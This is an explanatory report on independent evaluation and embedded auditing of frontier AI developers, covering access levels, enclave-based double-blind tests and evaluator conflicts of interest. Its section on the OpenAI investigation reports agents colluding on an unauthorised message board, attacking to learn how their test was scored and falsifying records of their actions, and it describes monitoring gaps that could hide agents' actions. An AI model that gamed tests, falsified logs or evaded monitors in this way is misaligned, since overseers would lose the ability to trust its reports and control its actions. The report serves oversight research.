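The evaluator needs capacity for 28 runs at once to finish all 4,000 hours within the six days, assuming nothing breaks. If it can't get enough capacity, it can drop to three runs of each task. METR's repeated runs suggest that this is usually better than dropping 40 of the tasks.

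The eight hours here are the model's working time, which is usually much shorter than the time a person would need, so many current tests would fit more easily. But the example leaves out the time people spend checking the records. Five runs of 100 tasks produce 500 records, and spending 15 minutes checking each for cheating, refusals and broken tools would add 125 hours of work. Three people would need more than a week, and they can't finish until the last run is in.

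### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator with access only to the public product can learn how it responds on the day of the test. If the product refuses to help with a virus, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. The developer may also change a filter the following week. Such tests are useful for checking complaints and comparing products, and anyone can run them without permission. However, they come too late to affect the release.

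An evaluator who can test unreleased versions with filters on and off can distinguish the model's abilities from the effect of its safeguards, as SecureBio did with Sol. Brundage and colleagues still call this black-box access, because the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers without seeing how the model produces them. They would also give evaluators the model's written reasoning and its logits, the scores it uses to pick each next word. The reasoning can sometimes reveal that a model suspects it is being tested or plans to cheat.

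Access to the model's internals allows further tests. An evaluator with the weights (the numbers that training produces) or the activations (the signals inside the model as it works) can look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. An evaluator with permission to fine-tune the model can check whether a little extra training brings out an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. ARC couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023. White-box access covers everything inside the model, and grey-box access falls between that and prompting alone.

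An evaluator with complete access to one model still learns little about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges the tested system correctly but misjudges the overall risk. A company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a riskier internal model with wider permissions. It may protect customer accounts well but its model weights badly, so that a thief could steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. To find such problems, an auditor needs to interview staff and see records of incidents, decisions and computing use.

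Records can also show whether a test result still applies. A system can become more dangerous after the test if the company gives its model a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep checking that the system in use matches the one they tested, and to withdraw a conclusion when its assumptions no longer hold.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

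Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in access, time and method. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, cover a single engagement at each of the first two levels and a year at each of the other two.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
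| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to important systems, samples of logs, incident records, and interviews | Careless practice, broken rules and selective reporting in the areas examined | Hidden training runs, and problems in areas not examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars |
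| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, checks of the hardware, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars |

At AAL-1 an auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its rules for this release. A customer would learn much more about the company from the second report, even if the test scores in both were identical.

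Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, all depending on investment. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and they suggest governments might one day need it to check an agreement between the United States and China.

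SecureBio's work is only roughly comparable, because SecureBio tests one area of risk and doesn't claim to audit a company. But its four business days with Astra are well short of the few weeks that even the lowest level normally takes. A developer that releases a model every month or so couldn't have a separate AAL-2 audit for each release without the audits overlapping. AAL-2 makes more sense as a regular audit of the whole company, with shorter tests of each new model in between.

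### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, supports outside assessments only "where appropriate" and if they are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose". It says outsiders can supply expertise, confirm a developer's claim, or test the claim with independent methods. On this view, the right amount of access depends on the task. For example, a virologist checking one test result doesn't need the model's weights or the minutes of a safety meeting.

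The case for secrecy is strong. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate deeper audits, accept much of it, acknowledging that giving auditors more access could expose trade secrets or material important to national security to leaks, theft or sabotage. Thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers. A railfree model is a particular worry because its lack of guardrails would make it useful to attackers as well as evaluators. Each additional organisation with access to such a model gives attackers another possible way to reach it.

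A leading model typically holds the top place in Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks. A developer that waits twenty business days, or four weeks, for a full assessment of the finished model could lose more than half of that time. If it keeps improving the model during the assessment, the results will be for a version that nobody will use.

These arguments justify some limits better than others. Security is a good reason not to email the weights to a small nonprofit, but it isn't a reason to end an evaluator's existing secure access after four days. A developer can save time by giving evaluators early checkpoints and keeping the final days for checking what has changed. Brundage and colleagues also point to ways other industries already share secrets safely. A company considering a takeover, for instance, may send a "clean team" to study the target's confidential records while keeping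 that team out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. An AI developer could likewise give auditors monitored computers or have them work on its premises.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret from the developer, and a monitored laptop wouldn't help with that. When they test a model through its developer's API, the developer receives their questions as readable text. SecureBio and others rely on contracts to keep those questions out of training, and some developers promise not to store them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that such promises can't rule out an accidental leak. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but the researchers know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

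In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test designed to protect both secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that develops AI auditing methods and employs Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that Google couldn't see. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

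The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. Before uploading anything, the developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test only after both sides have approved the code, releases the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

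A developer may want to keep parts of the code that runs the model secret, but an evaluator who can't read that code can't be sure that it won't copy the prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues deal with this by letting the developer hide some lines, while software confirms that the hidden lines use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

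This last safeguard was incomplete in the Gemini test. Rewriting Google's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI had to accept some Google code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list. The test also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report on what the enclave was running, even though Google owned the model and supplied the cloud.

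Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. This was probably true in their test, and the prompts were much less likely to leak by accident than through an ordinary API. But someone who suspected Google of deliberately cheating would still have had to trust it on some points. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose these gaps and plan to work on them.

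The 2026 test was still a large step beyond its predecessor, because both sides put in material that they wanted to keep private. In 2024, Anthropic and the British institute tried an earlier version of the same software, developed by the nonprofit OpenMined, with GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Both the model and the data were already public, so that trial protected no real secrets, as OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

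The double-blind test addresses secrecy better than it addresses the rest of the developers' case for limits. An ordinary API test already keeps the weights with the developer, so making that kind of test double-blind mainly benefits the evaluator, whose questions stay private. The developer would gain more if evaluators used enclaves for deeper work, because an evaluator's code could in principle examine a model's internals inside the enclave without the developer handing over the weights. The Gemini test didn't try this, and Trask and colleagues published no scores from it, so it is better evidence that the arrangement can work than of how safe the model is.

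The technique also doesn't yet suit the largest models or the shortest deadlines. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, while frontier models need many working together, and the protection still doesn't extend across them. The encryption itself adds less than 5% to the computing required. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and on reviewing each other's code. An evaluator with a four-day window would have to finish both before the window opened.

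## Evaluators who work inside the developer

AVERI tested Gemini without seeing how Google uses or supervises its models. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving these evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers.

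### What a test through an interface misses

Testing through an API can show what a model is able to do, but some of the danger depends on how the company uses it. Suppose two developers use equally capable models as coding agents. The first lets its agents edit a copy of the code, and a person approves each change. The second lets them change live systems and reviews one action in a hundred. Both models would get the same score on an outside test, but a misbehaving agent at the second company could do far more damage before anyone noticed.

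To tell the two companies apart, an evaluator has to know what tasks the agents get, what they are allowed to do and who or what is watching them. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a developer built a replica of its systems for outsiders to test, evaluators would struggle to confirm that it matched the originals, and it would soon be out of date because developers constantly change their models, tools and permissions.

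At Anthropic, METR found a flaw in how the live system classified agents' activity, which could have left some of that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A simplified replica of the system might well have left it out.

Working on site can also be safer for the developer. Remote evaluators need credentials that travel over the internet, and a thief could steal them. On site, the company can issue its own computers, escort visitors and check what they take away. European Central Bank inspectors already work this way at the banks they inspect, in lockable offices with read-only access to the banks' systems.

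The developer still takes some risks. Evaluators may overhear things unrelated to their work, and could later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period, like the one-year ban that stops some senior American bank examiners from taking paid work at banks they have supervised. An evaluator's notes could also end up in court. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessment is voluntary, a company that agrees to it takes on legal risks that its rivals can avoid by refusing.

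### METR's exercises in early 2026

Charnock and colleagues count METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. A single METR tester found new weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents, which is good evidence that Anthropic's staff had missed things. The findings are much weaker evidence of how many weaknesses remained, since the tester had looked at only part of the monitoring.

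METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was broader but examined each company in less depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared material that included their internal models' unedited written reasoning and private information about how they monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

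Most of this work was not strictly embedded. METR could test the models itself, but it depended on the companies for much of what it knew about their internal practices. It concluded that agents couldn't sustain a large rogue deployment against a serious effort to stop them, and that conclusion therefore relies partly on the companies' accounts of their own defences. METR also drew on an embedded exercise, apparently the one at Anthropic, but that covered only part of the monitoring at one of the four companies.

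### The summer at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research carried out two exercises at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The first tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August and is described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each organisation sent one researcher. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI required them to be accompanied on site, and the computers it issued to them never left the building.

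METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The second exercise investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved during the Hugging Face breach. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned a two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and again for 15 and 16 August to examine a fuller set of records.

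METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored.

Three people could not read all this. Even if they had read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript, and every transcript was extremely long. So they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits. One of their automated classifiers was so poor at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that METR merged the two categories.

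The records also omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity, and in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All the falsification that METR saw was small in scale, but even an evaluator with full access to a company's logs has to consider whether agents have altered them.

The return visits helped the investigators catch a mistake. They had thought a label in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. An evaluator who gets one batch of data and cannot ask further questions could easily publish a mistake like that.

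OpenAI defined the investigation's dates and scope, which excluded the company's handling of the incident, its plans to prevent another, and earlier incidents during training. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

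Six days was enough to establish much of what the agents had done. METR has since said that a full investigation would also trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and test whether the planned fixes address them. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Which arrangement came first

Charnock and colleagues list the March work at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment and the Hugging Face investigation as the second. By starting date, the investigation was third, because the monitoring test at OpenAI had begun eight days before the investigators' first visit. METR and Redwood announced that test only on 22 October, after Charnock and colleagues had published their paper in September.

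The companies seem to use "embedded" more narrowly than Charnock and colleagues, who include short pilots and investigations. In September Anthropic described embedded evaluation as new and wrote about it mostly in the future tense, although METR had already spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring. OpenAI called its November agreements the first phase of its embedded assessments, although outsiders had worked in its offices that summer. Both descriptions make sense if "embedded" means a planned programme of access to the company.

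### From the September pledges to signed agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier AI companies give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

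Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Accenture's Faculty will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Faculty's evaluators are to watch models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic conceded that many details were unsettled and no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so Accenture can do similar work for other developers.

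METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The six-person team has company equipment and a place to work. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), its access to internal tools and systems nearly equals that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. This access is close to the standard Charnock and colleagues proposed. The arrangement also takes up a good part of METR's small staff.

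On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord of September.

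Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. It will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, which it calls subversion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
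- Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

An ordinary test before release mainly helps assess the second claim. To assess the first and third, Apollo needs training records and logs of how staff have used the models, so this work has to happen inside the company.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs and can accidentally reward cheating. METR can examine checkpoints, samples of the model's training and test attempts, and monitoring records. It will set its own priorities within that one run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on another test of the company's monitors.

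A proposal on METR's website recommends that evaluators examine a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. The OpenAI agreement covers the first two, at least in part.

Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI to study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right, judging by the published description. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than a report written for outsiders would. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training a model.

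| Arrangement | Scope | People and time | Contact with staff | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Faculty staff, with investment planned over five years | Direct conversations with employees | No settled reporting rules in September |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Employee-like access in Anthropic's offices | METR publishes, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
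| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run, then monitoring | Two planned assessments | As OpenAI agrees the work requires | Findings published after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
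| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Embedded researchers in a first phase | Works for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings published, after the same redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | First phase | As OpenAI agrees the work requires | Findings published after the same redaction |

### What the evaluators can publish

Access is less useful to the public if the evaluator can't report what it finds. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others. METR could state at the top whether it thought OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description in the text, and it wrote that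 OpenAI had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

The terms of the July monitoring test were stricter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose the redactions independently, and said they expected more openness in future.

Informal pressures, as well as formal terms, can influence a report. METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in had affected its judgement calls on drafting and redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it suggests that an evaluator who depends on an invitation may soften a report without being asked.

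One reader, commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes.

According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. It can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), which can remove evidence that readers need to check those conclusions.

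METR's 5 November report on Anthropic shows how much working inside the developer can matter. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR's staff were uncertain and partly disagreed, and redactions limited how much detail they could give about the acceleration.

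In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help others go faster too. That's a reasonable argument for secrecy, but outsiders can't tell whether it justifies every redaction. McCandlish added that the project was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, so the report can't show how the new arrangement is working.

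Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. If an engineer mentions that a monitor failed for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip or an honest mistake. But if the logs are outside Apollo's agreed scope, OpenAI would decide whether the public learns about the failure.

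### Critics of OpenAI's agreements

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee without Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

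Interviews matter because an evaluator doesn't know in advance what to ask for. Staff can point out a problem that appears in no document, or explain that a document is out of date. If OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may interview, it can steer Apollo away from dissatisfied employees, even unintentionally, by picking the people who run each system. Apollo can suggest names. But if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management might say nothing.

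OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet approved and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defended the access, saying it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

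Apollo called its pilot with OpenAI an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish independent conclusions. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable, but it can withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. On 1 October, a post listed in Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) had argued that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify four claims about scheming. The pilot falls short of that because it lasts four months and covers agreed models.

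It also falls short of some of Charnock and colleagues' recommendations. They want continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take unresolved concerns to the company's board. Two reports in four months is frequent enough, but a third is not guaranteed. Their paper accepts that a developer may refuse a request for information if it gives a specific reason, so OpenAI's right to withhold some material departs less from their recommendations than its control over interviews does.

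The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access in any ordinary sense. It is still much better than testing a model only through an API, because Apollo and METR will also be able to examine records of the model's training. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, not only access. An evaluator with a narrow question and the right data might learn more than one who can move freely around the developer's offices.

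### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with the assessors, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

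Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to such organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

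Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove her access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter did not cover, and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, gives no specifics because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. METR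 declined to comment.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI may have a good case for the dismissals that it won't make public, or the researchers may be right that its stated reasons were a pretext. Balesni and Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. Their worst fear did not come true, as OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later. But Korbak argued in November that the terms showed OpenAI quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

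The dismissals could weaken embedded assessment even if OpenAI's account is correct. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management. OpenAI's remaining staff have read that two colleagues lost their jobs after being told they had talked too much, or in the wrong way, to outside evaluators. Since OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what the two did wrong, a cautious employee can't tell which conversations are safe, even with an assessor on the approved list.

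## Who pays the evaluator and how payment affects findings

An evaluator with good access may still hesitate to report everything it finds if the developer is also its customer. Under the auditee-pays model, the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer. Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for such contracts can turn audits into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. AI evaluators rely on donations and payments from developers to differing degrees, so some are much more exposed to this problem than others.

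### When softening a finding pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist, described to CNBC what an auditor might ask itself before publishing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A simple calculation shows when that worry should win. Let F be the value of the future work an evaluator hopes to get from a developer, and p the extra chance of losing that work if it reports frankly. Let q be the chance that someone discovers a softened finding, and D the damage to the evaluator if they do. Softening pays when

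pF > qD

Suppose future work for a client is worth $2 million to an evaluator, and a frank report would raise the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. The expected cost of being frank is then $600,000. If the evaluator softens the report instead, and there is a 5% chance that someone discovers this and it loses $5 million in business from other clients, the expected cost is $250,000. The evaluator is $350,000 better off softening the report, and being frank would be better financially only if the chance of discovery were above 12%.

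| Illustrative case | Expected cost of a frank report | Expected cost of softening it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600,000 | $250,000 | Soften |
| Rechecks raise the chance of discovery to 20% | $600,000 | $1 million | Be frank |
| The developer no longer picks the evaluator, and p falls to 5 points | $100,000 | $250,000 | Be frank |
| The developer also brings in $10 million of other business | $3.6 million | $250,000 | Soften |
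| The same other business, with rechecks | $3.6 million | $1 million | Soften |

The last two rows show why side business matters so much. With $12 million at stake, frank reporting would be more profitable only if the chance of discovery exceeded 72%.

None of these cases includes a bonus for a favourable result. The AEF-1 standard forbids payment that depends on findings, which is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee can still hope to be hired again.

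Few evaluators would make this calculation consciously. Brundage and colleagues mention both deliberate and unconscious bias towards the client, and an evaluator can usually soften a report without lying. It can accept a narrower scope, choose milder wording or leave out a finding that it can't quite prove. Others are unlikely to discover any of these choices, especially in AI, because outsiders usually can't get the unreleased version of the model to repeat the test.

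The calculation can also favour frankness. A developer that needs sceptical customers or officials to believe a report has a reason to hire an evaluator known for being difficult, and p could even be negative. That depends on whether anyone who matters to the developer reads the report critically.

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, is the standard example of an auditor with a conflict of interest. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and, according to Tech Policy Press, ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and the scandal ended Andersen's work as an auditor. Even the risk of so severe a penalty had not deterred the firm. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and hardly needed Enron to stay in business, but the partners who handled the account probably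 needed Enron much more.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best-known experimental evidence comes from factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to have their pollution audited and chose and paid the auditors themselves. The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system and changed several things for the rest:

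- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A second team went back to some plants and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true level was typically higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Emissions from the plants they audited also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters.

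The fall in emissions is the more impressive result. Better records alone would have been of some use, but the plants also cut emissions before the regulator acted, apparently because they expected it to act on the audit reports. In the calculation above, assignment and central payment reduced p, and the second measurements raised q. Paying auditors for accuracy rewarded honest reporting directly. Because the researchers introduced most of these changes together, the main comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

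An evaluator that hopes for another contract from OpenAI has much the same incentive as an auditor who hopes for another contract from a dye factory. Rechecks could also work for AI if developers kept a copy of each tested checkpoint. A second team that reran 20 of an evaluator's 100 tests, chosen at random, would have a 20% chance of including an altered result if there were only one, and a 68% chance of including at least one if there were five.

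Other parts don't transfer well to AI testing. Different teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, and the law defines which readings are too high. AI evaluators may get different scores for the same model because they used different tools or because the model's answers vary, and they may then disagree about what the scores mean. A recheck would therefore catch an invented score much more easily than a generous conclusion.

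Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants, and plants couldn't refuse an audit, while frontier developers mostly can. Finally, random assignment needs several competent auditors for each job, but only one or two outside groups may be able to test a frontier model for a particular biological risk.

The Gujarat auditors routinely reported false numbers, and nothing comparable has come to light about the main AI evaluators. The size of the improvement in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to what to expect in AI, where there is probably less outright false reporting to remove.

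### The ties evaluators disclose

METR has the strictest published policy on money. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that the free computing it receives and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI developers, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies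 or their executives, but this only partly answers his objection, which is also about personal ties.

Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a developer might leave METR with very few people who understand how developers train their models.

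Accenture has a larger conflict, which is commercial. The two companies had already set up an Accenture Anthropic Business Group as part of a partnership to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's models. If Faculty's evaluators found that a new model shouldn't be released, Accenture's consultants might have less to sell. This arrangement matches the fourth row of the table, except that much of the money would come from Accenture's other clients. NPR noted that the two companies didn't mention the possible conflict in their press releases about the evaluation deal.

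Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, though with some reluctance, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic argued that the work was too urgent to wait and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

In Accenture's favor, it is putting its own money into evaluation, and a firm that wants to sell evaluations to other developers has a reputation to protect. D is therefore large for Accenture, but it was also large for Andersen.

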